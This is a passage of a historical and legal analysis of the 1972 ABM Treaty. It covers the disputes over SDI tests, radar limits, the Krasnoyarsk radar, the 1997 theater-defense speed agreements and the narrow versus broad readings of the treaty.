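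The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988) described Zenith Star as still under legal review in April 1988. A Pentagon memorandum from the same year, which Bunn read in a partly declassified version, approved the plans. The reviewers argued that Zenith Star's laser was not bright enough for a real attack, in which it would have to destroy many missiles in quick succession. Bunn agreed, but he thought they had chosen the wrong standard, because the treaty banned a substitute for an interceptor, and an interceptor only has to stop one missile.

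Bunn's standard seems closer to the treaty. A single Sprint missile could not have stopped a Soviet attack either, but nobody doubted that it was a component.

The Pentagon also argued that Zenith Star would not be ready for combat, because the equipment took at least half an hour to prepare and its batteries lasted half an hour and then needed a day to recharge. Bunn found no legal basis for this argument. He asked whether the United States would accept a Soviet mobile ABM radar just because its batteries ran down quickly.

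A better argument was that the laser turned too slowly to hold its beam on a passing missile for long. Bunn accepted that this would greatly limit it as a weapon. But he did not know whether engineers could easily make it turn faster, and the Soviet Union could not have found out without a detailed inspection. Even a slow-turning laser might count as a banned prototype or breadboard model of a weapon.

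To avoid testing the laser in an ABM mode, the planners intended to fire it at rockets that accelerated downward instead of upward. The rockets would also be closer to the laser than most missiles would be in a real attack, and would move more slowly relative to it. Bunn did not think the downward flight path was enough to keep the test from being in an ABM mode.

The sensors raised similar questions. During the high-power tests, fairly poor sensors would follow targets that carried beacons and reflectors, and Bunn thought the Pentagon had a good case that these sensors could not replace a radar. At other times, the four-meter mirror would serve as a telescope for much better sensors. The Pentagon said this telescope's field of view was too narrow for it to replace a radar. Bunn inferred from drawings that the view was narrow mainly because of a set of "blinkers" around the mirror.

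Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist who had written a classified report on SDI testing, said in 1988 that it was "very unclear whether and how" Zenith Star could comply. Gerard Smith had complained more broadly in 1985 that the administration's account of SDI's compliance read like "the work of expert tax lawyers".

In 1988, Brent Scowcroft, who later became President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, suggested a simpler way to judge a planned test: "Would we raise objections if we saw the Soviets conducting the same test?" Bunn thought Zenith Star clearly failed this standard. The question can't settle whether a test is legal, since governments also object to things their rivals have every right to do. But asking it would have made American officials consider that the Soviet Union could use any excuse they invented too.

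In early 1990, SDI announced a smaller laser test. It would cost about $300 million and, by one report, use kilowatt lasers instead of megawatt ones. Bunn expected these lasers to raise few legal problems. But SDI's new director, Lieutenant General George Monahan, said that if the smaller test went well, Zenith Star might become more powerful and closer to a "weapons-grade prototype".

### Interceptors that never reached orbit

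SDI also wanted interceptors that would wait in orbit and attack missiles as they rose. By 1990 its preferred design was a small interceptor called a brilliant pebble, which it planned to test in about a dozen flights over three years.

A rocket would launch each pebble from a fixed site at Kwajalein so that the test would not count as space-based. The pebble would operate briefly in space and then fall back toward the earth without entering orbit. The United States had long taken "space-based" to mean "in orbit", so Bunn accepted that this launch method was legal.

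The Pentagon still acknowledged that a field test of a full prototype of a space-based weapon would count as banned development, even if the prototype never went into orbit. SDI therefore planned to leave the main rocket off the interceptor and fly only the front end, with its sensors and small steering engines. The launch rocket would supply nearly all the energy, and the front end would fall onto its target from above. Because the main rocket was missing, the planners could argue that they were no longer testing a component.

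Bunn thought they had overlooked the sensors. A pebble was supposed to find and hit its target without help from a radar, so its sensors took the place of a radar. SDI planned to start testing them against strategic missiles in the summer of 1991. Bunn reasoned that if a prototype of a space-based interceptor was illegal even on a short flight, a prototype of a space-based sensor should be illegal too.

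Bunn also worried about breakout, because after many flights of this kind a country might need only a few tests in orbit before it deployed the weapon. The Soviet Union could use the same method, so he wanted the two governments to close the gap through a new agreed statement.

### The attempt to use numbers

Some people who had worked on the treaty thought its vocabulary was no longer adequate. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate it and now advised Reagan on arms control, met Rhinelander in early 1987. They disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had accepted limits on new technologies in 1972. But according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nitze thought this was not the central issue, and Rhinelander agreed. "The real issue," he said, was "what is a component".

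Nitze had already discussed this with Velikhov, the Soviet physicist. They had listed the new technologies, including lasers, particle beams and weapons that destroy a target by hitting it. Under Velikhov's approach, the two governments would set a level of capability for each technology, with separate levels for continuous and pulsed lasers. They could test freely below that level and would agree on what counted as testing in an ABM mode for anything above it. The treaty already used a numerical threshold in this way to separate large radars from small ones.

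Rhinelander liked the idea and believed the Soviets were thinking along the same lines. Nitze said the treaty did not limit tests of a device until the two countries agreed to call it a component. Rhinelander wanted them to apply a "rule of reason" in the meantime. Nitze's position gave a government a strong incentive to avoid agreeing that anything new was a component. Rhinelander's depended on both governments being reasonable about their own programs.

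A limit on brightness would have simplified the argument over Zenith Star. Negotiators would have had to choose between the brightness needed to destroy one missile and the much higher brightness needed to stop an attack. Once they had set the limit, the batteries and the direction of the target's flight would have mattered much less. Negotiators would still have needed a way to measure the laser's brightness. A government that agreed to a limit just above its own current technology would also have given up very little.

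Sensors were harder to deal with. Velikhov's approach would have restricted them only if engineers tested them together with something that could destroy a missile. The telescope on the 767 could then have operated at full capability, as long as it did not guide an interceptor. The restriction would have covered the brilliant pebbles, because each carried both a sensor and the means of destroying its target.

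According to an account in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on Nitze's papers from March 1987, the Soviet space scientist Sagdeyev told the American physicist Sidney Drell that he wanted to update the treaty's list of components. He suggested replacing "radars" with sensors of every kind, adding space stations to "launchers", and adding lasers and similar weapons to "interceptors". This would have put the telescope on the 767 in the same category as a radar. Two senior Soviet scientists had suggested nearly opposite rules for sensors within a few months of each other.

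The official Soviet position that March was stricter than either. As at Reykjavik, Moscow wanted no tests of new kinds of components in space.

Some devices would not have fitted easily into any of these schemes. SDI was building a large fixed laser at White Sands, where the treaty allowed it, and hoped eventually to bounce the laser's beam off mirrors in orbit to reach distant targets. Bunn argued that the laser and the mirrors would then form a single component with an illegal part in space. But a mirror generates no power of its own, so a limit on lasers might not have covered it. Nitze told Rhinelander that no one had thought of mirrors in space in 1972, and that the treaty "just doesn't deal with such questions".

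### Whether the treaty slowed SDI

In his October 1985 memorandum *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, Nitze told Robert McFarlane, then Reagan's national security adviser, that the traditional, narrow reading was sufficient for the whole $26 billion SDI program, even if Congress provided all the money. He warned against provoking Congress, the allies and the Soviet Union over freedom to test that the program would not need for some time. Officials who wanted that freedom, by contrast, often said that the narrow reading was holding SDI back.

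Abrahamson partly agreed. He told a Senate subcommittee in March 1987 that SDI could stay within the narrow reading for the rest of Reagan's presidency, but that keeping to it longer would cost money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Delay in Broadening ABM Pact Costly, SDI Chief Says*.

Drell thought neither reading of the treaty would hinder SDI for about a decade. He told Nitze that an interceptor's guidance package then weighed about 20 pounds, so the whole interceptor would weigh between 250 and 500 pounds. To make the weapon practical, engineers had to reduce the package to perhaps 2 pounds, and they would do most of that work in laboratories. They would not need to test it in space against a target on a missile's path until the end. Drell thought the flights SDI officials wanted in the meantime were meant to impress people in the Pentagon and Congress.

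Nitze replied that his friends in the program considered realistic space tests necessary. But later that month he complained to Secretary of State George Shultz that SDI officials had refused to discuss the details of the tests they would recommend under the broad reading.

Holmes and Weinrod gave examples of tests that the narrow reading prohibited. SDI could not test a space-based interceptor against a ballistic missile, run the plume-detecting satellite at full capability in a realistic test, or combine airborne and space-based sensors with interceptors. They considered these combined tests essential because each part of a defense might work well alone and still fail when connected to the others.

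The Pentagon made a similar case in a report that Congress had required. In 1987 it estimated that the narrow reading would add about $3 billion to the program's cost up to full-scale development, the stage in which contractors would prepare a weapon for production. Frank Carlucci, then Reagan's national security adviser, told the president in his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that a program designed around the broad reading could save that money and preserve the option of deploying a first defense in 1994, if Congress provided enough funding.

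SDI's managers wrote in their 1988 report that the narrow reading would limit them to studying mobile and space-based defenses through simulations and experiments with equipment that could not do the real job. They would learn more slowly how the parts worked together and might discover problems later. They acknowledged that they could keep to the faster schedule under the narrow reading if they had more money and the government accepted less certainty that the defense would work.

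These estimates deserve some caution because they came from a department whose leaders wanted the broad reading. The budget also seems to have been at least as large an obstacle as the treaty in these years. Congress cut the Pentagon's request for SDI by $1.6 billion for fiscal year 1988 alone, more than half the estimated cost of the narrow reading over the whole period before full-scale development. SDI's managers expected that cut and the reductions planned for later years to delay full-scale development by one to two years.

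Money problems also make it harder to judge how much the treaty affected particular tests. *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reported that the contractor for the Airborne Optical Adjunct had identified a possible overrun of about $103 million after a year. Bunn says that SDI later reduced the aircraft's capability to save money. Some of the weaknesses that made the aircraft easier to defend as legal under the treaty may therefore have had little to do with the treaty.

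The treaty affected the design of individual tests from early on but probably did not delay the program much in its first years. Its larger effect would have come later. Bunn and SDI's managers agreed that the United States could not realistically test space-based weapons and sensors while it kept to the narrow reading. The Pentagon's schedule for a program under that reading had the country leaving the treaty two years before full-scale development began. A president would therefore have had to give up the treaty before a realistic test had shown that the defense could work.

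## Weapons and radars built for other purposes

In 1972 the Soviet Union had an extensive network of missiles for shooting down aircraft. American negotiators worried that Soviet engineers could improve those missiles enough to stop nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union might then acquire a nationwide missile defense without openly building one.

An air-defense missile works much like an ABM interceptor. In both cases, a radar tracks the target and guides a rocket toward it. But an aircraft is large, fairly slow and rarely flies above 30 kilometers, while a strategic warhead is small and arrives from space at several kilometers a second. Stopping the warhead takes a faster interceptor and a more capable radar, but no particular interceptor speed or radar power separates air defenses from missile defenses.

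Under Article VI(a) of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each country promised not to give its other missiles, launchers and radars "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles", and not to test them "in an ABM mode". The Department of State told Nixon that the treaty did not restrict air defense as such, but did prohibit testing or converting it for an ABM role. The United States had also insisted that the treaty allow defenses against short-range missiles, because it wanted to be able to protect Europe from Soviet ones.

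The ban on capabilities was hard to apply. In a February 1990 report on Soviet compliance, the George H. W. Bush administration acknowledged that virtually any air-defense missile has some ability against strategic missiles, and that the treaty banned only a "meaningful" ability. Nobody had defined "meaningful". The ban on testing looked more promising, because the other country's satellites and radars might be able to observe a test.

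### Testing a weapon "in an ABM mode"

The treaty does not define "tested in an ABM mode", but on April 7, 1972, the US delegation told the Soviet delegation how it understood the phrase. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* lists this explanation as a unilateral statement, so it was not a joint view.

The American delegation wanted to stop either country from testing other equipment for ABM purposes, but it did not want to interfere with legal ABM tests or ordinary air-defense tests. It said, for example, that a missile would count as tested for ABM purposes if it flew against a target on the path of a strategic missile, or if it flew to an altitude where an air defense would have nothing to shoot at. A radar would count if it measured a cooperative target of this kind during reentry, or if it took measurements in conjunction with an ABM test at the same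 test range. The delegation exempted radars used for range safety or for instrumentation (recording data about a test).

Most of these criteria concerned things an outsider might observe, such as a target's path, but the exemption depended on why engineers had switched the radar on.

In 1972, the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, suggested to the Senate that non-ABM weapons should not be tested against targets faster than 2 kilometers per second or at altitudes above 40 kilometers. American officials used this "Foster Box" to decide which of their own tests needed further legal review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, but a test outside the box could still be legal.

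The exemption for range safety and instrumentation soon caused trouble. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence observed a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet air-defense system, operating at Sary Shagan during ABM tests. The radar might have been used for range safety or instrumentation, or Soviet engineers might have been learning to track warheads with it. The United States raised the matter in the SCC, the joint body that handled compliance questions, and the activity stopped shortly afterward.

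The two governments then negotiated a definition, which their commissioners initialed on November 1, 1978. It appears in the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI*:

| Equipment | American criteria, April 1972 | Joint definition, November 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher | Fires an ABM interceptor | Fires an ABM interceptor |
| Missile | Flies against a target on a strategic missile's path, in conjunction with an ABM test at the same range, or higher than air defense requires | Is an ABM interceptor that attempts an interception under the guidance of an ABM radar, or that leaves an ABM launcher under such guidance |
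| Radar | Measures a cooperative target of this kind during reentry, or takes measurements in conjunction with an ABM test at the same range | Guides an ABM interceptor, or tracks a strategic missile in conjunction with an ABM radar that is guiding or tracking for an interceptor |

The joint 1978 definition was much narrower. Suppose an SA-5 radar had tracked a dummy warhead falling toward Sary Shagan on a day when nobody fired an interceptor. The American criteria would have counted this as a test in an ABM mode unless the radar was there for safety or instrumentation. The joint definition would not have, because no ABM radar was guiding an interceptor at the time.

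Separate promises covered some of the difference. The two countries agreed not to test air defenses and ABM components at the same range at the same time. They also agreed not to measure strategic missiles with air-defense radars used to record data at these ranges.

The definition did not apply to early-warning radars, space-tracking radars or radars built only for instrumentation. Other radars might detect a strategic missile by accident while doing their normal work. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978) explained for the American side that a missile passing through a radar's field of view did not count as being tracked. *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* gave the same explanation for the Soviet side.

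The definition was also partly circular. Under Article II, a radar could become an ABM radar by being of a type tested in an ABM mode, but applying the 1978 criterion for missiles required already knowing which radars were ABM radars. The wording did not clearly cover an air-defense missile that attacked a strategic missile while guided by its own air-defense radar, though the separate ban on giving air defenses an ABM capability presumably did. The commissioners postponed discussion of interceptors that could find their targets without an ABM radar, and SDI was soon designing such weapons.

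The promise about simultaneous tests also had a gap, because a government could say that its air-defense radar had been operating but was not being tested. After new American complaints about Sary Shagan, the Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding Related to Paragraph 2 of Section III* (1985) replaced the rule about testing with a stricter one about operation. Neither country would launch a strategic missile toward an ABM test range, or an ABM interceptor from the range, while air-defense equipment there was operating. If a hostile or unidentified aircraft appeared during a launch, the country could use its air defenses but had to notify the other side within 30 days.

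To apply the 1985 rule, an analyst only had to establish that the radar had been on while the missile flew, not what Soviet engineers wanted to learn.

Both understandings were secret, and in 2000 the Congressional Research Service still described the 1978 text as classified. Their secrecy made it hard for the public to judge accusations of cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* charged that the Soviet Union had repeatedly tested air-defense missiles in an ABM mode at altitudes above 100,000 feet (about 30 kilometers). That is roughly the upper limit for aircraft, so some of the tests might have met the American altitude criterion of 1972, but the joint definition of 1978 does not mention altitude.

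The Bush administration's 1990 report had a similar weakness. The administration charged that the Soviet Union had "probably" violated the ban by operating air-defense radars during ABM tests, but acknowledged no known violations of the 1978 definition. The charge depended on the 1972 unilateral statement, which the Soviet Union had never accepted.

It was also doubtful that the SA-5 posed a military danger. A 1978 US government report concluded that the system would need many more tests, of a significantly different kind, before it could stop strategic missiles. Soviet engineers would also have had to make visible changes to other parts of the system, which they had not done.

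### The limit on radar power

A country could also prepare for a missile defense by building large radars for some other declared purpose and connecting them to interceptors later. Agreed Statement F therefore limited phased-array radars according to their "potential". To calculate it, one multiplies the radar's mean emitted power in watts, P, by the area of its antenna in square meters, A:

P × A ≤ 3,000,000

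A more powerful radar produces a stronger echo from a distant object, and a larger antenna collects more of that echo. The negotiators used mean power because radars usually transmit in short pulses and pause between them to receive echoes.

A radar that emits 1 million watts during each pulse but transmits only 2 percent of the time has a mean power of 20,000 watts. With a square antenna 10 meters on a side, its potential is 20,000 × 100, or 2 million, so it could stand anywhere. If the antenna were 15 meters on a side, the potential would be 20,000 × 225, or 4.5 million, and the radar would need to fall under one of the exceptions.

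The figure of 3 million came from a real radar, the smaller of the two large ones allowed at a site defending missile silos. The two governments assigned that radar the value in Agreed Statement B, so any radar above the limit was more powerful than one already intended for missile defense.

A satellite could photograph a radar's antenna, but the other government had to estimate its power. Other countries can pick up a radar's signals, which provide some evidence. According to an American message of August 1988, published by the State Department, the Soviets complained that a new radar at Vardø, Norway, had emissions close to those of ABM radars tested at Kwajalein.

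Agreed Statement F had several exceptions. It allowed larger radars at permitted ABM sites and test ranges. A country could also build large early-warning radars, but Article VI(b) required them to be on the edge of its territory and face outward. A radar placed this way can detect an attack but contributes little to defending the interior. Buchheim's statement applied the same threshold to instrumentation radars, allowing those above 3 million only at ABM test ranges.

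The treaty did not limit the power or location of radars used for tracking objects in space or monitoring treaty compliance. But a large radar can track both satellites and warheads, so this exception depended heavily on what a government said the radar was for.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In mid-1983 American intelligence discovered a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It stood about 740 kilometers from the nearest Soviet border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory.

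The Soviet Union said that the radar would track objects in space, which would have made it legal. The United States said that it was an early-warning radar in a forbidden place. The radar had separate buildings for its transmitter and receiver, both angled to detect objects coming over the horizon, and it closely resembled eight new Soviet early-warning radars. It would also fill a major gap in their coverage. American officials saw no convincing reason to track satellites with a radar of this design from this site.

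A separate issue was whether the radar could help run a missile defense. In September 1987 the Soviet government let a group from the US Congress inspect it. The visitors found shoddy, unfinished buildings with ordinary windows and no protection against a nuclear explosion. The radar would have depended on electricity from outside the site.

The radar's frequency was also wrong for guiding interceptors. It was reportedly meant to operate at about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of the frequency of modern radars built for that purpose. A low frequency works for detecting missiles at long range, but it gives less accurate positions, and nuclear explosions can easily black out the signal. The CIA reportedly concluded that the radar was not well designed for missile defense. Harold Brown, a former defense secretary, said in 1985 that it was an early-warning radar in the wrong place and not a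 great threat.

Whether the radar violated the treaty therefore depended on the standard used. It was legal judged by its stated purpose, but its location and design made it a violation. Radars were limited because they could manage a missile defense, and this one would have done that poorly.

A radar's location is easier to check than its purpose, since a government needs only a photograph and a map. But the treaty exempted space-tracking radars, so the United States had to show what kind of radar the Soviet Union was building at Krasnoyarsk before its location mattered. A rule that confined every radar above 3 million watt-square meters to the border or a permitted ABM site would have avoided that argument. It would also have prevented both countries from building powerful space-tracking radars inland, which both wanted to be able to do.

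The Soviet Union seems to have been trying to save money. To close the gap legally, it would have had to build one or even two radars in northeastern Siberia, far from the main transport routes, at much higher cost.

Soviet leaders changed their position slowly. In October 1985 they offered to stop building the radar if the United States gave up new early-warning radars at Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales Moor, in Britain. Gorbachev halted construction unilaterally in October 1987. In July 1988 Soviet negotiators offered to dismantle the equipment if Washington would keep to the narrow reading of the treaty, and that September Gorbachev suggested turning the site into an international center for space research. The United States kept insisting that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar without conditions.

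The Soviet Union agreed to do so in September 1989. The following month Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Supreme Soviet, the country's legislature, that the radar was "to put it bluntly, a violation of the ABM Treaty".

The Soviet complaints about Thule and Fylingdales had some merit. The United States was replacing older early-warning radars at both sites with phased-array ones, and neither site was on the edge of American territory. The United States said it was modernizing existing sites and that the treaty allowed this, but the Soviet government said the radars were new. Rhinelander, the negotiators' former legal adviser, rated possible violations on a scale from 0, for full compliance, to 100, for the clearest breach. He put Thule at about 60 and Fylingdales at about 70. Sidney Graybeal, another member of the delegation, defended both radars.

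The radars at Thule and Fylingdales, like the one near Krasnoyarsk, would have added little to a missile defense. In February 1990 the United States agreed to let Soviet experts visit the Thule and Fylingdales radars.

### When a radar was mobile

In the 1970s the Soviet Union tested two radars that were easier to install than earlier ABM radars. By some estimates, a crew could assemble the larger one, Flat Twin, from modules on a prepared site in several months. The smaller one, Pawn Shop, fitted in a van-sized container. Both were undisputedly ABM radars, and Article V banned them if they were "mobile".

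American negotiators told the Soviet delegation that "mobile" components were those "designed to be moved frequently during their service life", and that the ban on them would not necessarily cover a system transported from a factory to its site. They were thinking of the SA-2, a Soviet air-defense system that crews could take apart and quickly set up somewhere else. They reportedly considered a component mobile if a crew could move it within a week.

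In 1975 Soviet crews took apart a Flat Twin radar at Sary Shagan and moved it to the Kamchatka peninsula, on the Pacific coast, within months. Most earlier ABM radars had taken years to build. The move also raised the question of whether Kamchatka was a legal test range, since the American list of test ranges from 1972 named only Sary Shagan on the Soviet side.

The two governments resolved the question about the range in their 1978 statement, which recorded that Kamchatka had been an ABM test range when they signed the treaty. For new ranges, a country now had to notify the other within 30 days of starting certain kinds of construction. This was looser than the American position of 1972, which required prior agreement for each new range.

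Whether the Flat Twin and Pawn Shop radars were mobile remained in dispute. In 1978 the US government concluded that they were "clearly not mobile", because crews could not easily move or hide them. It estimated that a single operational site would take about half a year to build and a nationwide defense would take years. The Reagan administration later called the radars a "potential violation". In 1990 the Bush administration described Pawn Shop as "road-mobile" but said Flat Twin was neither truly mobile nor immobile.

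The earlier assessment seems more convincing, because nobody had reported a Pawn Shop moving before the Soviet Union dismantled them, and a radar is not mobile just because a truck can deliver it. But the Reagan administration's underlying concern was reasonable. The treaty restricted mobile defenses partly because slow construction gave warning, and a radar that takes only months to install removes much of that warning even if it never moves again. A limit on installation time would have addressed this concern more directly than a restriction on "mobile" radars.

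Another dispute began in 1987, after Soviet crews dismantled some of these radars at Sary Shagan. Parts of a Flat Twin and an empty Pawn Shop container turned up near an electronics plant at Gomel, which was neither an ABM site nor a test range. The Soviet government said it would use the parts in the civilian economy. Before American inspectors had visited, the Reagan administration called the presence of this equipment at Gomel illegal "deployment", another word the treaty does not define.

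The inspectors went to Gomel that December and found the radars in pieces. Graybeal compared this to sending an American radar from a test range back to its manufacturer, Raytheon, and taking it apart there. The Soviet Union denied any violation but later destroyed the remaining parts. It also proposed agreed procedures for dismantling such radars in the future.

### Drawing a line by speed

The problem of weapons built for other purposes became more urgent after the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles at Israel and at allied forces in Saudi Arabia. The United States was already planning better theater missile defenses, meaning defenses against missiles with ranges too short to count as strategic. Many would be mobile or based on ships, so Article V would ban them completely if they counted as ABM systems.

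The ABM Treaty does not define how far a missile has to fly to be "strategic". A related 1972 agreement on offensive weapons used a minimum range of 5,500 kilometers for land-based missiles, but it also covered some Soviet submarines that carried a missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometers. By the 1990s, both countries had retired their older, shorter-range submarine missiles. China had a land-based missile, the CSS-2, that could fly 3,500 kilometers. A boundary at 1,400 kilometers would have put defenses against the CSS-2 under the treaty.

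Negotiators turned to speed because it is closely related to range. A missile on a minimum-energy trajectory takes the path that requires the least speed to reach its target. If one treats the Earth as a smooth sphere and ignores the air, the Earth's rotation and the altitude at which the engines stop, the required speed is:

v = 11.2 km/s × √(s / (1 + s)), where s = sin(d / 2R)

Here d is the range, R is the Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometers, the angle is in radians, and 11.2 kilometers per second is the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

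For a range of 3,500 kilometers, d / 2R is 0.275, s is 0.271 and the square root is 0.462, so v is about 5.2 kilometers per second. For 10,000 kilometers, s is 0.707 and the square root is 0.643, so v is about 7.2. The Congressional Research Service gives similar figures, with a peak speed of around 5 kilometers per second for the CSS-2 and at least 7 for modern strategic missiles.

| Range | Speed from the formula | What it corresponds to |
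|---|---|---|
| 420 km | 2.0 km/s | The target speed in the Foster Box |
| 1,000 km | 3.0 km/s | The target speed Russia first proposed |
| 1,400 km | 3.5 km/s | The Soviet submarine missile covered in 1972 |
| 3,500 km | 5.2 km/s | The Chinese CSS-2 |
| 5,500 km | 6.1 km/s | The 1972 boundary for land-based missiles |
| 10,000 km | 7.2 km/s | An intercontinental missile |

When talks began in 1993, the United States proposed counting an interceptor as an ABM only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometers per second. American officials knew that some of their planned defenses might in theory work against faster missiles, so they wanted an interceptor's status to depend on tests.

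Russia wanted to judge interceptors by their capability, even if it had never been tested. It suggested classifying an interceptor as an ABM if it could hit a target traveling at 3 kilometers per second, and limiting interceptors to the same speed. The proposal would have allowed THAAD, an American army system whose interceptor reportedly flew at about 2.8 kilometers per second, but ruled out the interceptors the US Navy was considering, with speeds of 4 to 4.8 kilometers per second. Russia also wanted to limit how many theater defenses the United States deployed and where, because it feared that they could weaken its nuclear deterrent.

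President Bill Clinton and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, settled the main remaining differences at Helsinki in March 1997, and representatives signed the agreements in New York that September. The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) covered land-based, sea-based and air-based interceptors that flew no faster than 3 kilometers per second. These would automatically comply with Article VI(a) as long as nobody tested them against a target that flew faster than 5 kilometers per second or had a range above 3,500 kilometers.

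The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) applied the same target limits to faster interceptors, but meeting those limits did not automatically make an interceptor legal. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet on Second Agreed Statement on ABM Treaty* (1997), each country was still responsible for judging whether its own faster systems complied with Article VI(a). The United States had already judged that its fastest planned system, Navy Theater-Wide, complied. Russia could raise objections in the Commission, and some Russian observers thought the United States would need Russia's agreement before deploying such a system, but the Clinton administration denied that Russia had a veto.

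The two countries also agreed not to develop, test or deploy space-based interceptors for use against theater missiles. American officials said that nobody could reliably tell these from space-based ABM interceptors. Strategic missiles spend longer outside the atmosphere, so an orbiting interceptor that could hit a theater missile could hit a strategic one more easily.

Russia had wanted further limits on fast interceptors but had to accept statements of plans instead. In the Helsinki statement, printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997), both sides said they had no plans for land-based or air-based theater interceptors faster than 5.5 kilometers per second, or sea-based ones faster than 4.5 kilometers per second. Either country could change its plans. They also agreed to exchange technical data and to give notice of tests, including the type of interceptor and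 the launch sites.

### Why the 1997 agreements failed

Critics who favored missile defense thought the agreements restricted weapons that the treaty had not. The Heritage Foundation's *The Clinton Administration's Dangerous ABM Agreements* argued that the rules for slower interceptors would deny American forces a potentially powerful defense against missiles like the Scud. That claim is hard to accept, because such short-range missiles are far below the limits for test targets. The Clinton administration said that all six of its main theater programs could continue, and five of them used interceptors slow enough to comply automatically.

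The critics had a stronger argument about faster interceptors. They expected American officials to weaken their designs to avoid long disputes with Russia, which some critics called "dumbing down". The statements of plans could then become limits in practice. The ban on space-based interceptors also ruled out what some critics considered the most promising technology, though the administration had no plans to build any.

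Some supporters of the ABM Treaty thought the agreements allowed too much. A defense tested against targets at 5 kilometers per second would still be of some use against faster ones, because its performance declines gradually. A warhead covers 100 kilometers in 20 seconds at 5 kilometers per second and in about 14 seconds at 7.2, so the defense has about 30 percent less time. That makes interception harder but not necessarily impossible.

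The critics also objected to a principle in the agreement on faster interceptors. Theater defenses were not to pose a "realistic threat" to another party's strategic nuclear force. A government could meet that standard if its defenses could not stop enough missiles to matter in a war. The Pentagon had reasoned similarly when it claimed that the Zenith Star laser was legal because it could not stop a large attack. But the critics read Article VI as prohibiting a government from giving even one interceptor the ability to stop one strategic missile.

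Satisfying both groups of critics is difficult. A limit based on test targets is fairly easy to monitor, because other governments can track a target missile and estimate its speed and range. But it leaves some untested capabilities unrestricted. Russia's original proposal would have covered more of them, but the two governments would have had to agree on what an interceptor could do in a test that nobody had run.

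The agreements never took effect. Under their terms, they could do so only together with a separate memorandum naming Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as the Soviet Union's successors under the ABM Treaty. Some members of Congress opposed the memorandum because they believed the treaty could lapse without the Soviet Union, leaving the United States free to build a national missile defense. Others worried that three additional parties would make the treaty harder to change.

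The Clinton administration at first argued that the memorandum did not need the Senate's approval. The Senate forced it to agree to submit the memorandum by attaching a condition to an unrelated agreement on conventional forces in Europe. The administration also agreed to submit the agreements on theater defenses, but wanted to wait until Russia's parliament had approved START II, a treaty to reduce strategic nuclear weapons. The parliament did so in April 2000. By then Clinton's officials were seeking larger changes to the ABM Treaty and considered delaying the agreements further. The Senate never approved them, and they never entered into force.

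## The narrow and broad readings of the rule on future technologies

Suppose American engineers in the late 1980s had put a laser on a satellite and fired it at a rising missile, with no plans yet to deploy such weapons. The test would have been illegal under the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty, because Article V banned the development and testing of space-based "ABM systems or components". It would have been legal under the broad reading, in which that phrase covered only the interceptor missiles, launchers and radars of 1972.

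As Harbour points out, the dispute was a narrow one. The two readings differed only over new kinds of devices in orbit or on aircraft, ships and vehicles, and only over the stages before deployment. The tests in question were field tests:

| Activity | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Testing an interceptor missile in orbit | Banned | Banned |
| Testing a laser weapon at a fixed site on an agreed test range | Allowed | Allowed |
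| Testing a laser weapon in orbit | Banned | Allowed |
| Deploying a laser weapon | Banned unless the two countries amend the treaty | Banned unless the two countries amend the treaty |

The only explicit rule on new technologies is Agreed Statement D, one of seven statements that the heads of delegation initialed on the day of the signing. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* gives its full wording. Statement D begins with the obligation not to deploy missile defenses except as Article III allows. It then covers ABM systems "based on other physical principles" that might be "created in the future", with components "capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars. Any "specific limitations" on these systems would be subject to discussion in the Standing Consultative Commission and to agreement through the treaty's amendment procedure.

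Robert McFarlane, then Reagan's national security adviser, announced the broad reading in a television interview on October 6, 1985. Nitze wrote to him the next day that the legal position was ambiguous and that lawyers were divided. The Heritage Foundation had already argued for the broad reading that April, although its paper mislabeled Statement D as Statement E.

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, made the fullest official case for the broad reading. He argued that Article II defines ABM systems by the components they had in 1972, and that Statement D assumes countries may create newer systems. If the rest of the treaty covered those systems, he said, Statement D would be redundant. He also argued that Soviet negotiators had refused to accept limits on future systems.

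His most thorough critic was Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, who studied the classified negotiating record. Nunn denied that the treaty's wording was ambiguous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets an order for weighing this kind of evidence. A reader starts with the ordinary meaning of the text, in its context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and considers how the parties have applied it since. The reader can then use the negotiating record to confirm the result, but can use it to determine the meaning only if the meaning is still unclear.

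### The definition in Article II

Article II first gives the function of an ABM system, "to counter strategic ballistic missiles" in flight. A comma follows, then the words "currently consisting of" and a list of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

A laser that destroys missiles fits the first part of the definition but is not on the list. Sofaer argued in a 1986 Harvard Law Review article, which Harbour quotes, that the list was part of the definition, so an ABM system had to perform the function described and also consist "of the type of components that existed 'currently'". If he was right, a laser in orbit was not an ABM system, and Article V did not apply to it.

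Harbour replies that, in English, a phrase set off by a comma normally adds information without narrowing what came before. For example, "Tom ate the pies, throwing away their crusts" describes what Tom did. Without the comma, it would mean that he ate only the pies that were throwing away their crusts. She admits that this may be "a very fine point", and it carries even less weight because the Russian text of the treaty had equal authority.

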